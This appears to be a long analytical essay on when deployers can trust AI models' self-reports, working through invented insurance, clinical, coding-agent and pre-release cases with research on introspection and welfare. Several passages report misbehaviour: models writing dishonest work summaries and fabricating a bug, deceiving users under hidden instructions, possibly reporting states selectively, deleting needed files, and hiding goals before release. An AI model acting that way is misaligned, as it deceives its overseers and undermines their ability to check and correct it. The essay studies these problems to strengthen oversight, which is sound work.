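Reading a model's full reasoning isn't a dependable solution either. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) removed single sentences from models' reasoning to find which ones influenced a later sentence. They asked 80 people to pick the influential sentence from four candidates. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In one example, "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", not on the earlier sentence that gave the distance. Participants with more education or more experience of AI did no better.

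### Four ways to handle a report

| Choice | When it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the report | It can't change the reader's decision, or the reader can't check it | True warnings go unused |
| Show it with measured error rates | The reader makes the decision and has something useful to do in response | The reader misunderstands the rates or stops checking |
| Send it to a trained reviewer | The right response varies from case to case | The reviewer gives it the wrong weight |
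| Use it only to trigger a check | A "yes" justifies the same check every time | Checkers become careless after many false alarms |

For the insurance alarm, using the model's reply to trigger a check seems best. The software can send every claim that gets a "yes" to a checker without showing anyone the reply or the model's explanation. That way, a "no" can't reassure adjusters, and nobody has to decide how much weight to give a "yes". The operator can also add a few randomly chosen claims to the queue to get some evidence about claims on which the model answered "no".

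False alarms are still a problem, because checkers will find nothing in about 15 of every 16 flagged claims. If they become careless and find only half of the disturbances, the checks lose money. The operator can measure what share they find by adding claims with known disturbances to the queue.

A reviewer who sees the reports needs training in how much to trust them, and general experience with AI is no substitute. The reviewer can practice on the labeled test claims from earlier, which give the immediate feedback that live work lacks. About one practice alarm in 16 should be true, as in live use. If half of the practice claims were disturbed, the reviewer would wrongly learn that a "yes" is usually right.

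If an adjuster must see the report, the display should give the result of the calculation instead of the model's wording: "About 6 in 100 claims with this alert have a problem, compared with 1 in 100 overall." If it showed only hit and false alarm rates, the adjuster would have to do the calculation. The operator has to keep the figure current.

Many companies use a general warning label instead. Bo and colleagues tested one with 400 people, who answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated how many beans were in a jar. The label was an instruction to verify the model's advice and adapt it to the problem. It improved appropriate reliance on the logic questions but not on the bean estimates. Highlighting uncertain words, or hinting at the answer without giving it, generally made people rely less on good advice as well as bad. Across all the groups, accuracy on the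 logic questions rose from 36.0% to 46.1% with the model's advice. It would have reached 62.1% if people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's when one of them was right.

Even this label may stop working, since Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring a warning they see every time. It also worked on questions that people could reason through themselves. Readers have no way to check a report about an internal state, so telling them "Please verify" is useless.

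Hiding an unreliable report is better than adding a warning label when neither possible reply can change what the reader should do. At best, a label makes people act as if they hadn't seen the report, and hiding the report does this whether or not they would have read the label. Hiding is also better when the report is likely to reassure people. A customer who reads "nothing unusual affected this decision" may not appeal, and small print underneath is unlikely to change that. If customers can ask the model directly, the operator can have it decline to answer and explain how to ask for a review.

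A label makes more sense when readers can check the claim themselves. If the model is unsure whether a policy covers flood damage, it can tell the customer so and link to the relevant clause.

An operator who wants to show adjusters the "no" replies should first test their effect by hiding them on a random half of claims. If adjusters pull 10% of claims for a closer look when the replies are hidden, about 3,200 claims in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 8% when they are shown. Such a fall would be a good reason to hide the "no" replies.

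## Training better reports and deciding when to rely on them

Suppose the insurance operator's model still misses 80% of disturbances. The operator can try a different prompt or a lower cut-off on the probability of "yes", both of which are easy to change. If neither helps, a developer who can change the model itself may be able to train it to report better. Training also makes the operator's existing hit and false alarm rates out of date, because they describe the model before training.

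### Training a model to report injected concepts

In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B, a small open model, to detect injected concepts by training it further on examples of the desired answers. Half of the examples had a concept vector added at the last token of the question, and the model learned to answer that it detected a thought about that concept. The other half had no injection, and it learned to answer that it detected nothing. The examples covered 40 concepts, four injection strengths and five wordings of the question. The results after training are for 20 other concepts, which were not in the training examples.

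| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injection | 1.2% | 95% |
| Reported it and named the concept | 0.4% | 70% over all strengths, 85% at the best strength |
| False alarms | 4 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The 85% is 17 concepts out of 20, so its 95% interval runs from 64% to 95%.

If these rates held for insurance claims, training would improve the model's "no" answers the most. Suppose 1% of claims are disturbed, and the trained model has a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%, which is about the highest false alarm rate that is plausible given the 60 clean controls. A "no" would then lower the chance of a disturbance from 1% to 0.05%, compared with 0.83% for the untrained model. A "yes" would raise it to 16%.

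But the controls were very easy. Because nothing was injected, they could differ only in the wording of the question and by chance, so they provide little evidence about false alarms on long or odd claims. Fonseca Rivera also leaves open whether the model would notice strong activations that arise naturally, for example from an emotional prompt.

A much smaller change can have a similar effect. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the researchers gave Gemma 3 27B a bias vector, a single list of numbers added at one layer on every input. They trained it with 400 concepts and tested it on 100 others. Detection of injected concepts rose by 74.7 percentage points, and detection with correct naming rose by 54.7, with no false alarms. Because the vector is the same on every trial, it can't carry information about whether a concept was injected, so the model must already have had that information.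 The researchers conclude that the vector mainly produces a "more assertive reporting style".

A more assertive model is useful to the operator as long as it still rarely raises false alarms on real claims. The developer also has to check for side effects. The same paper describes a follow-up study by Rivera and Africa in which training a model to detect injections weakened its refusals.

### Training a model to describe its reasons

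The operator also wants to know which features of a claim drove a decision. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 invented decision-makers, such as a Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each decision-maker had random weights for five features, such as ceiling height. The models trained on 50 of each decision-maker's choices but never saw the weights.

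The researchers used the models' new choices to estimate the weights they had learned, then asked the models to report those weights in separate conversations. They then trained the models on accurate reports for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. They also tested reports about preferences that had not been trained into the models. The table gives the correlation between reported and actual weights.

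| Preferences | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | GPT-4o-mini before | GPT-4o-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained into the model | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| The model's own | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Common sense can't explain the results for the trained preferences, because the weights were random and the original models' guesses were almost uncorrelated with them (0.10 and −0.01). Singh and colleagues, who are skeptical of most such experiments, call this the most carefully controlled positive result in the literature. The evidence about the models' own preferences is weaker, because an outsider might guess that a model prefers a larger condo.

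If the weights and the reports both follow bell curves centered on zero, a correlation of 0.74 means the model correctly identifies whether a feature counted for or against an option about 77% of the time, up from 68% at a correlation of 0.54. An operator who can rerun claims with small changes can estimate the weights from the decisions, as the researchers did, and needs the reports only where this method is too slow.

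Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Training a preference into a model may also give the model a tendency to describe that preference. They tested only choices between options with several features, so their results don't show that a model can learn to report a disturbance.

Anthropic's counterfactual reflection training aims instead to change what a model does. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through thousands of tasks and asked questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They trained the model only on written answers based on Anthropic's principles for it, then tested it without interruptions.

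One test used 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and made one up. The model had to summarize its progress, and the training lowered its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing the patterns for ethical words that the training had strengthened raised the score on the bug transcripts back to 0.22, so the training seems to work by changing what the model represents during the task.

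The training improved the model's behavior, but the researchers didn't measure whether the model described its own states more accurately. A progress summary describes the model's actions, which an operator can check against a log. The training therefore gives the operator no reason to treat any self-report differently.

### Reading the activations instead

A developer can also use an activation oracle, the kind of separate model that Torrielli and colleagues tested for confidence, instead of relying on the model's own account. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles to answer questions about another model's activations and tested them on tasks far from their training. In a secret-word test like the one Torrielli and colleagues used, the oracle named the word and the model's goal of getting the user to guess it.

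An oracle can work even when the model under study denies everything, but its fluent answers may be confabulated. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle can also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, in which case anyone with the transcript could answer just as well.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behavior. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that had only the transcript. A developer who wants to use an oracle should measure its hits and false alarms on the operator's claims and compare them with those of a model that reads only the claim.

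### Whether training teaches a shortcut

A trained model may have learned a shortcut or a style of answering. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning often teaches a shortcut. They trained small models to report their own internal values, such as one neuron's activation at a particular word. They could overwrite that value and check whether the report changed to match.

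After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports were accurate on new text. But when the researchers overwrote the value, the reports often didn't change to match, especially for neurons in later layers. The models had apparently learned to infer the value from other information that usually goes with it. The researchers call this causal bypass, and they argue that a test needs both natural and altered states.

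| Accurate on natural states | Accurate on altered states | What the model has probably learned |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | To guess the state from cues that usually go with it |
| No | Yes | To notice interference, without reading its ordinary states |
| Yes | Yes | To read the state |

Fonseca Rivera tested only altered states, so the trained DeepSeek model may detect only interference. Plunkett and colleagues didn't alter the weights while the models were reporting them, so their models may have learned to guess.

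Tang and colleagues largely fixed the problem by also overwriting values during training and teaching the model to report the new value. This also made reports about natural values more accurate on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali. However, the ability didn't carry over to neurons or layers left out of training. They point out that their test may be too strict, because other parts of a network can compensate for an altered neuron.

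Some self-report training carries over to new settings. *Would this change your answer?* reports that models trained to predict how prompt changes would affect their own behavior also improved on a separate test with hints. The researchers knew of no earlier training in causal self-reports that had carried over to an entirely new setting. A developer should therefore expect to train and test reports of each kind of state separately, and not count on wider improvement.

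The insurance operator can't overwrite neurons, but it can ask the developer to leave some material out of training and use it for three tests.

1. A new kind of state. If the model trained on planted instructions and irrelevant postcodes, test it on misleading dates.
2. An untrained prompt. Ask the question in words that the training never used.
3. Matched controls. Plant the same sort of instruction in two sets of claims, then rerun the claims without it to see which decisions it changed. A model that has learned to react to planted text will say yes to both sets.

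If the model passes the tests on planted instructions but fails those on dates, only its reports about planted instructions should change status. Fonseca Rivera also warns that a model that can report its states accurately could learn to report them selectively, which is another reason to score serious cases separately.

### Staged reliance

A model that passes these tests has passed only on prepared cases. The operator can extend trust in steps, as Utah is doing with AI prescriptions. In October 2026, the state approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for topical acne treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample.

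The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) grants permission for twelve months and only for the services in the company's proposal. All parties must sign a written approval for any change to the proposal.

An earlier Utah pilot shows why review should continue after a good test. Doctronic told regulators that its AI had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. In the pilot's first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of its renewal recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The size of the drop is uncertain because the two figures measure different things and the second comes from Doctronic's own physicians. Physicians also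 review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, so a good record with one class doesn't reduce review for another.

By the rule of three, if 100 prescriptions contain no errors, the error rate is probably below 3%, and if 500 contain none, it is probably below 0.6%. Samples this small can't rule out rare harms. If one prescription in 1,000 causes a serious reaction, the first 100 will include no such case about 90% of the time.

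For self-reports about rare states, 100 error-free cases can show even less. If 1% of claims are disturbed, 100 random claims will include no disturbed ones 37% of the time, and a model that always answers "no" would then have a perfect record. The operator should therefore count the disturbed claims the model has handled as well as the total.

The insurance operator could use four stages.

| What a "yes" does | What the operator needs before the next stage |
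|---|---|
| Nothing, but the software records it | Test results that justify a $50 check |
| Sends the claim to a checker | Enough checked alarms to show that most are true |
| Blocks the payment, and a person reviews every block within a day | Few wrongful blocks for each kind of claim |
| Blocks the payment, and a person reviews a weekly sample | No further stage |

Each stage produces evidence for the next. If checkers find that 40 of 60 alarms are true, the 95% interval for the share of true alarms is about 54% to 77%, which is above the 50% threshold for blocking a payment. This result doesn't justify skipping checks after a "no", because the checkers see only claims with a "yes".

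Reviewing weekly samples can take weeks to reveal a problem. If 3% of blocks become wrongful and a reviewer looks at 20 a week, the chance of seeing at least one wrongful block is 46% in the first week and 91% over four weeks. The operator should set the sample size by how many weeks of undetected errors would be acceptable.

### When a report should go back to absent

| Event | Why the old evidence may no longer apply |
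|---|---|
| New model version | Training can change hits and false alarms |
| Changed system prompt, persona or question | The model may say yes more or less readily |
| New user group or kind of claim | Disturbances may be rarer, and harmless oddities more common |
| Unexplained drift in the share of "yes" replies | Something has changed, and the operator doesn't yet know what |

Small changes in prompt format can affect how accurate a model's self-reports are. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that Gemma raised no false alarms when the user and assistant labels were reversed or removed, though it detected fewer injected thoughts. When the question was put inside a story, or the speakers were given names, the model claimed to detect thoughts that nobody had injected.

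Trained reports may sometimes remain accurate after an update. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that models trained on a fixed set of explanations of their behavior could keep track of later changes in that behavior. This makes a new version more likely to pass the retest, but the operator still has to run the test.

To detect drift, the operator needs to know how much the number of flagged claims normally varies. If the office handles 2,000 claims a week and 3.17% usually get a "yes", the model will flag about 63. Chance alone will rarely take the number below 40 or above 87. A week with 100 could mean that the model has become more likely to answer "yes", or that fraud has increased. The operator should stop automatic blocks and immediately audit a sample of the new alarms, because switching off the alarm without checking could let fraud through.

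After any of these events, the operator can rerun the saved test claims. If the results match the old ones, the report can return to its previous stage; otherwise it starts again at the first stage. An expiry date, like the twelve months in Utah, forces a retest even if nobody notices a change. By the earlier figures, the alarm saves $4,150 per 10,000 claims when it only triggers checks, so turning it off for a week costs this office about $830.

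## Choosing the default and writing the rule

The insurance operator has tested one report from one model. Staff will ask that model many other things about itself, such as whether it understood a policy or treats some customers differently, and nobody will have tested those answers. The operator needs a default for them, and the cautious one is to treat every self-report as absent until someone shows that it is good enough for a particular use.

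### The case for starting from absence

An untested "yes" can be strong evidence, no evidence or evidence for the opposite. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect injections slightly more often when there were none than when there were. The document that made a Qwen model a good detector raised a Llama model's false alarm rate to 97%. A deployer who hasn't tested the exact model and prompt can't tell which case applies.

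Ignoring the answer usually does little harm, although in principle a strict Bayesian is right to use a best guess of the unknown error rates instead. A guess averaged over models like these would make a "yes" only slightly more likely when the state is present than when it is absent. Evidence that weak changes a decision only when the probability of the state is already close to the threshold for acting.

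The rarity of many states is a reason to do the calculation, but it doesn't support a blanket rule of treating self-reports as absent. The tested alarm justifies a $50 check even if only 1% of claims are disturbed. Some states are also common. If a model gets a tenth of its answers wrong, reports of low confidence would often be useful to its users.

False reassurance is a more serious danger. The tested model's "no" is almost worthless as evidence, but it could make adjusters careless enough to cancel the alarm's entire benefit. This argument applies only to replies that report no problem.

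Readers also find fluent explanations hard to discount, even when they know they should. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, argues that some self-reports should be excluded, as a court excludes evidence that would mislead more than it informs. Her main example is the stock denial that begins "As an AI language model". She traced it through the training of two families of small open models and found that it was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues used later. When she removed the chat template, the models lost most of their trained self-description. The denial looks like a first-person report, but its only known source is those dialogues.

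Šekrst would admit a self-report as evidence about a model's inner states only if it meets three conditions.

1. The content stays the same when someone reframes the question, even if the new framing presupposes the opposite answer.
2. The word "I" refers to the system that produces the report, under all those framings.
3. Either no stage of training made the wording a default, or experiments show that changing an independently identified internal state changes the report.

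None of the kinds of report she examined met all three. She accepts Lindsey's concept injection experiments as a real, though unreliable, case of a report that depends on an independently identified state. Konrad reached a similar view in *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, after altering the activations of three open models and asking them about states resembling emotions. Example answers taken from the wrong source shifted the models' reports toward that source, so he recommends checking that a report holds when the surrounding context changes before attributing it to self-knowledge.

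Deployers don't always need conditions this strict. The insurance alarm would probably fail the first, since rewording the question changes its error rates, but it can still be useful if the wording never changes and the operator has measured those rates. Courts exclude misleading evidence because a jury would hear it, but when software simply sends a claim to a checker, nobody reads the report and is misled. Exclusion makes the most sense when people will read the report and nobody can measure how often it is wrong, as with a model's claims about consciousness and many explanations of its reasons.

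### Discarded warnings and trained denials

Ignoring the tested alarm would cost the operator $4,150 per 10,000 claims. With an untested alarm, the operator doesn't know how much ignoring it would cost, and a rule against ever checking would keep it from finding out. Checking the first 60 alarms costs $3,000. If none is real, the share of alarms that are real is probably below 5%, the break-even point for a $50 check that could prevent a $1,000 loss, and the operator can stop checking. If five are real, the alarm is worth testing properly. Recording the replies without checking them costs less, but it doesn't show which alarms were right.

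Another objection is that a default of "no access" encourages people to mistake a trained denial for a finding. DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, held about 40 conversations with each of 115 models. In each conversation, the model chose a creative writing prompt for its own enjoyment, responded to it, then described and rated the quality of its thinking during the exercise. GPT-5.1 denied having preferences in 5% of the opening exchanges but denied experience in 85% of the closing surveys. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 0% and 50%. If the denial rate depends this much on the form of the question, a single denial is very weak evidence about the model.

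DeTure goes further and argues that a model trained to misrepresent its states "cannot be trusted to self-report accurately on anything else". The study doesn't establish this, because it did not test other kinds of report and nobody knows whether the denials of experience are false. An operator can measure how well a model's confidence predicts its errors, regardless of its claims about consciousness.

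Developers' instructions also make self-reports harder to interpret. *Background to Claude's uncertainty* reports that Anthropic's August 2025 system prompt instructed Claude to avoid first-person words such as "feeling" and "experiencing", and that the prompts for the Claude 4.5 models dropped this instruction. Anyone who compared Claude's answers before and after would partly have measured the change in the prompt. *Claude and performative uncertainty* describes an experiment in which two older Claude models reported experience in 0% to 2% of control trials, and in 100% of trials after a prompt that directed their attention to themselves.

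All this is good evidence against believing denials, which a policy of treating reports as absent already forbids. It doesn't support affirmations either, because the same training and prompts shape them. But it does suggest that a company following the policy shouldn't also train the model to stop producing the reports it ignores. Researchers quoted in Live Science's *Switching off AI's ability to lie* warn that suppressing reports of experience may make systems more opaque. Similarly, a developer who trains an insurance alarm to raise fewer false alarms may remove true ones as well, and an operator who looks only at the number of complaints would mistake this for an improvement.

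### Weak evidence about grave harms

The hardest case for the default is model welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that people could harm. Nobody can check a model's claim to be suffering, but ignoring a true one could be a terrible mistake. That risk may seem like a reason to count even very unreliable reports.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to let a model end abusive conversations, a precaution that has little downside. The developer thinks there is a 1% chance that such conversations harm the model, and that wrongly doing nothing would be 999 times as bad as taking the precaution needlessly. The action threshold is then 0.1%, so the developer should act even without a complaint from the model. A denial could reverse this only if it were about ten times as likely from a model that can't be harmed as from one that can. For a more disruptive step with a threshold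 of 10%, such as withdrawing the model, a complaint would justify acting only if it were about 11 times as likely from a model that can be harmed as from one that can't, and nobody has measured either ratio.

Grave stakes are therefore a reason to take precautions that require little sacrifice, based on the probability we had before the report, but they don't make the report more reliable. Anthropic gave a similar justification for letting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end some conversations. In the announcement quoted by *Claude ended the conversation*, the company said it was highly uncertain about the models' moral status and was looking for low-cost measures "in case such welfare is possible". *Claude, Consciousness, and Exit Rights* tentatively supports the feature while judging it unlikely that Opus 4 is a moral patient (a being whose interests matter morally).

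If the estimated chance of harm is close to the threshold, a weak report could change the decision, but only if we know whether the report should raise or lower the estimate. We can't be sure of that when the model has been trained to produce complaints or denials.

Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that interviews models about their welfare, accepts much of this but still thinks the interviews are worth doing. Participatory Mind summarizes the reasoning of Eleos's founder, Robert Long. Even if a model has states that matter, it may have no reliable way to report them, and its answers may come from training on human writing about consciousness. But an interview can still warn of possible distress. Long told Rodriguez that he doesn't dismiss models' welfare claims but sees reasons to wonder whether they are true.

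A red flag is useful when it leads to something people can examine. *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle* reports that a Claude model recommended helping users cope with the loss of models they had grown attached to, and that Anthropic did so. Anthropic could judge the suggestion by checking whether users struggle with such losses, without believing anything about Claude's inner life.

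Preferences allow a partial check too, because they should show up in what a model does. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) found robust correlations between stated preferences and behavior, but only in certain models and more clearly in some conditions than others. In a second experiment, the models' answers were generally inconsistent when the researchers varied the prompts. A developer could use a stated preference to decide which options to offer a model in a test, and then rely on what the model chooses.

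### Treating alarms and reassurances differently

These arguments support treating a model's untested self-report as absent when the model reports that nothing is wrong. If the model reports a problem, the untested report may prompt a small check, up to a fixed budget.

The rule has to refer to alarms and reassurances, because the meaning of "yes" and "no" depends on how the question is worded. If the operator asks "Did you handle this claim normally?", a "yes" is a reassurance. An office might approve a rule to act on "yes" when "yes" is the alarm. If it later switched to this question, it could skip checks because of the reply it meant to ignore.

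The budget matters because an untested model may raise an alarm on nearly every claim. If a model with a 97% false alarm rate screens 2,000 claims a week, a budget of 60 checks runs out within hours and costs $3,000. Without a budget, the office would spend about $97,000 in the first week. The operator should choose the 60 at random from the alarms, since the first to arrive may all come from one kind of claim.

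Measurement can remove the reason for treating the two kinds of reply differently. If the DeepSeek model that Fonseca Rivera trained did as well on insurance claims as on injected concepts, its "no" might justify skipping some checks. The middle rule applies only until such evidence exists.

The rule also works poorly when no check could settle whether a report is true. If a model says that a task distresses it, a developer can look for unusual behavior on that task or offer the model a different one, but neither would confirm the distress. In such cases, the rule can only ensure that someone looks into the report.

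### Two precedents

Satellite navigation is an example of not using information that may well be correct. An aircraft's receiver calculates a protection level, a distance that the position error should almost never exceed. If this is greater than the alert limit, the largest error that is safe for that phase of flight, the receiver marks the position as unavailable for that phase, even if the position happens to be accurate. On some approaches the vertical alert limit is 35 meters, while an aircraft crossing the ocean can tolerate a horizontal error of several kilometers, so the same signal can be good enough for cruising but not for landing.

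The insurance operator can apply this. The protection level is the 3% upper bound on false alarms, and the alert limit is the highest false alarm rate acceptable for a given action. The report is therefore available for a check that costs $50 and guards against a $1,000 loss, because 3% is below that action's limit of 3.8%. It is unavailable for blocking a payment, where the limit is 0.2%.

The comparison fails because the operator can't calculate a bound the way a satellite receiver can. The receiver can calculate a new bound for every position because it has more satellites than it needs, so it can compare their signals, and because engineers understand the physics of most errors. There is no comparable theory of errors in self-reports, so the operator has one bound for all claims, and nothing warns the office when a new kind of claim makes that bound wrong. Aviation standards for precise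 approaches also allow a dangerous undetected error only about twice in 10 million approaches. By the rule of three, the operator would need 15 million clean trials to demonstrate a rate that low.

A closer parallel is the assessment of patients who may be unable to communicate after a severe brain injury. The Coma Recovery Scale–Revised, a standard bedside assessment, includes six yes-or-no questions with obvious answers, such as whether the examiner is touching an ear. Communication counts as functional only if the patient answers all six correctly, which someone guessing would do one time in 64.

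Some clinicians find this too strict, because a tired or confused patient may be able to communicate and still get one question wrong. A patient who gets each question right 90% of the time passes only 53% of the time. Accepting five correct answers of six would raise that to 89%, but 11% of patients who guess would also pass. Which standard is better depends on what follows from passing, so an evaluator setting a pass mark for a model's self-reports should also start from the action threshold.

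The scale also rightly allows a patient who fails the six questions to receive credit for less reliable communication, and for following objects with the eyes or responding to commands. Doctors continue to treat the patient's pain and don't conclude that the patient feels nothing.

But correct answers to the test questions are weaker evidence of reliable self-reports in a language model than in a patient. When a patient can reliably signal yes and no, doctors have good reason to believe the answer to "Are you in pain?", because people can normally feel their own pain. A model's correct answers about visible facts, however many, are not evidence that it has access to its internal states, so the test questions have to be about the state itself. Six questions are also far too few to validate an alarm for a rare state, since six correct answers are compatible with an error rate of up to 39%.

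### What developers and regulators say

Lindsey, whose experiments provide some of the best evidence for introspection in models, advised businesses in an interview with VentureBeat that "you should not trust models when they tell you about their reasoning." He added that the results had also persuaded him not to dismiss models' introspective claims out of hand. Treating self-reports as absent by default, with exceptions for those that have been tested, fits both statements.

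Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values the company wants its models to have, acknowledges that Claude may be unsure whether its introspective reports are accurate. Anthropic also wants to avoid Claude "masking or suppressing internal states it might have", and it has committed to interviewing models when it retires them. So the company wants to hear the reports even though it doesn't vouch for their accuracy. Anthropic says that trust in an AI's judgment usually depends on direct checks, a track record or both, which is a sensible standard for self-reports too.

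Anthropic's practice on welfare is similar. NYU (2025), which hosted a discussion of the Claude 4 results, reports that Anthropic and Eleos both stressed that the evidence should not be taken at face value. According to the summary in *Eleos AI Research*, Eleos also found Claude Mythos Preview, the subject of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), much less suggestible on welfare topics than Opus 4. *Model Welfare Assessment* summarizes Anthropic's automated interviews with the same model, which rated its feelings about its situation as mildly negative in 43.2% of cases and warned in 83% of interviews that training might have made its self-reports unreliable.

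The warning is also a self-report. Training could have produced it, and a developer can't use it to determine how unreliable the model's other answers are. *Opus 4.7 Part 3* argues that a later model answered welfare questions as if it had been trained on how to answer them. A model can also become more consistent and less suggestible by learning the expected answer more thoroughly, so a deployer can't derive an error rate from either improvement.

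In its Model Spec, the published rules for model behavior, OpenAI tells its models not to make confident claims either way about their own consciousness, so their answers on that subject are evidence of compliance with the rule. On misconduct, OpenAI described in December 2025 how it trained a model to add a "confession" after an answer, saying where it had broken its instructions. The training rewards the confession only for honesty, so admitting a fault doesn't lower the reward for the answer. Confessions mostly concern actions, which other records can often confirm, and they suit the middle rule. Under that rule, an admission is worth following up, but a review is still needed when the model reports no faults.

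Several of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems affect self-reports, although the Act has no rule specifically about them. Providers must declare a system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. They must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An accuracy figure for the answers doesn't cover a confidence score shown beside them, so a careful provider would test and declare the accuracy of each separately.

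For some high-risk uses, a person affected by a decision can also ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it. Asking the model why it decided as it did would be an easy but poor way to write that explanation, because the model's account may leave out the real reason.

These duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The list includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but not the handling of car or travel claims, so the insurance operator may fall outside it, even though a false reassurance can still cause a customer to lose a claim.

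### Three deployments

The table applies the procedure to three invented cases.

| | Clinical tool | Coding agent | Model before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model reports | Its confidence that a referral letter is routine | Why it deleted a folder | Whether it has a hidden goal |
| Whether anyone can check it | Yes, if clinicians read a sample of the letters | Partly, by running the task again | Only in models given such a goal on purpose |
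| Base rate | 2% of letters marked routine are urgent | Unknown | Unknown, assumed to be 1% |
| Action threshold | 1% for a second reading | 5% for a set of reruns, 20% for a permanent fix | 0.1% for holding back the release |
| Permitted use | Deciding which letters get a second reading, after an audit | Choosing what to rerun first | An admission starts an investigation, and a denial counts for nothing |

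#### A clinical tool that shows its confidence

A hospital uses a model to sort referral letters into urgent and routine, and the screen shows a confidence figure beside each label. The hospital judges that missing an urgent letter is 99 times as bad as reading a routine one twice, so a second reading is worthwhile when the chance that a letter is urgent is above 1%. Since 2% of the letters marked routine are urgent, clinicians should reread every letter marked routine unless they can use the confidence figure to identify a group in which no more than 1% are urgent.

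Suppose that, of 10,000 letters marked routine, 7,000 have a confidence of at least 95%, and 35 of those (0.5%) are urgent. The other 3,000 include 165 urgent letters (5.5%). Skipping the second reading for the confident group saves 6,965 needless readings but misses 35 urgent letters, which count as 3,465 needless readings at 99 each. The hospital's net saving is equivalent to 3,500 needless readings.

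Here the reassuring reply is the useful one, so the hospital has to audit those replies before relying on them. If the auditors found ten urgent letters among 2,000 that the model was confident about, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 0.9%, just under the threshold. Five among 1,000 would put it at about 1.2%, which is above the threshold. The auditors also need to read letters chosen at random, because waiting to see which patients come back would miss those who went to another hospital.

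Until the audit is complete, the hospital should take the confidence figure off the screen and keep the second readings. Clinicians can read the low-confidence letters first, since they will read all of them anyway. After the audit, the software can route letters by confidence without showing anyone the figure, and clinicians can keep reading a few high-confidence letters to catch a change in the error rate. If there are too few pediatric letters to audit separately, clinicians should keep giving all of them a second reading.

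#### A coding agent asked why it caused a failure

A coding agent deletes a folder that a company still needs. An engineer asks why, and the agent replies that the name "old_data" made it look like a temporary copy. The engineer can use the log to confirm the deletion but not the agent's reason for it.

The explanation might still save time. If a set of reruns costs $20 and a correct lead saves $400 of an engineer's time, the reruns are worth trying when the explanation is at least 5% likely to be right. The models that Hao and colleagues tested disclosed mild planted reasons 14% to 71% of the time, so a plausible reason from an agent will often meet that 5% threshold, although those rates come from a different task.

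The engineer restores the saved state and runs the task 20 times with the original name and 20 times with a neutral one. If the agent deletes the folder in 12 of the first set and 2 of the second, the name matters, whether or not the agent had any insight into its decision. If the two counts are about equal, the engineer should drop the explanation, however sensible it sounded.

A permanent fix needs better evidence. Renaming folders across the company might cost $2,000 and prevent $10,000 of losses if the agent's explanation is right, so it is worth doing only if the explanation is more than 20% likely to be right. Without the reruns, the engineer has no good way to tell whether it is. Removing the agent's permission to delete folders may be cheaper, and it works whatever the reason for the deletion was.

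The engineer should also give the log to a second model and ask for likely causes. The agent can read its own log when it answers, so it may be inferring the cause as an outsider would. If the second model also suggests the folder name, the agent's self-report has added no information.

Digital Applied (2026) reports, from Anthropic's system card, that Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. People can check such summaries against the work, but these figures don't measure how often the model gives the true reason for a mistake. The incident report should therefore list the agent's explanation as a hypothesis, and name it as the cause only if the reruns support it.

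#### A developer questioning a model before release

Before releasing a model, a developer asks it whether it is hiding any goals, and the model answers no. Nobody can look up the true answer, and because each release involves a new model, the developer has too few similar cases to estimate a base rate.

Suppose a developer puts the chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal at 1%, and will hold back the release unless that chance is below about 0.1%. The model's denial could justify the release on its own only if a model with such a goal would admit it at least 90% of the time. The developer could test this by training models with known hidden goals and questioning them. About 30 such models would all have to admit their goals to show that the miss rate, the share that fail to admit them, is probably below 10%. If one of the 30 failed to admit its goal, the miss rate could plausibly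 be 15%.

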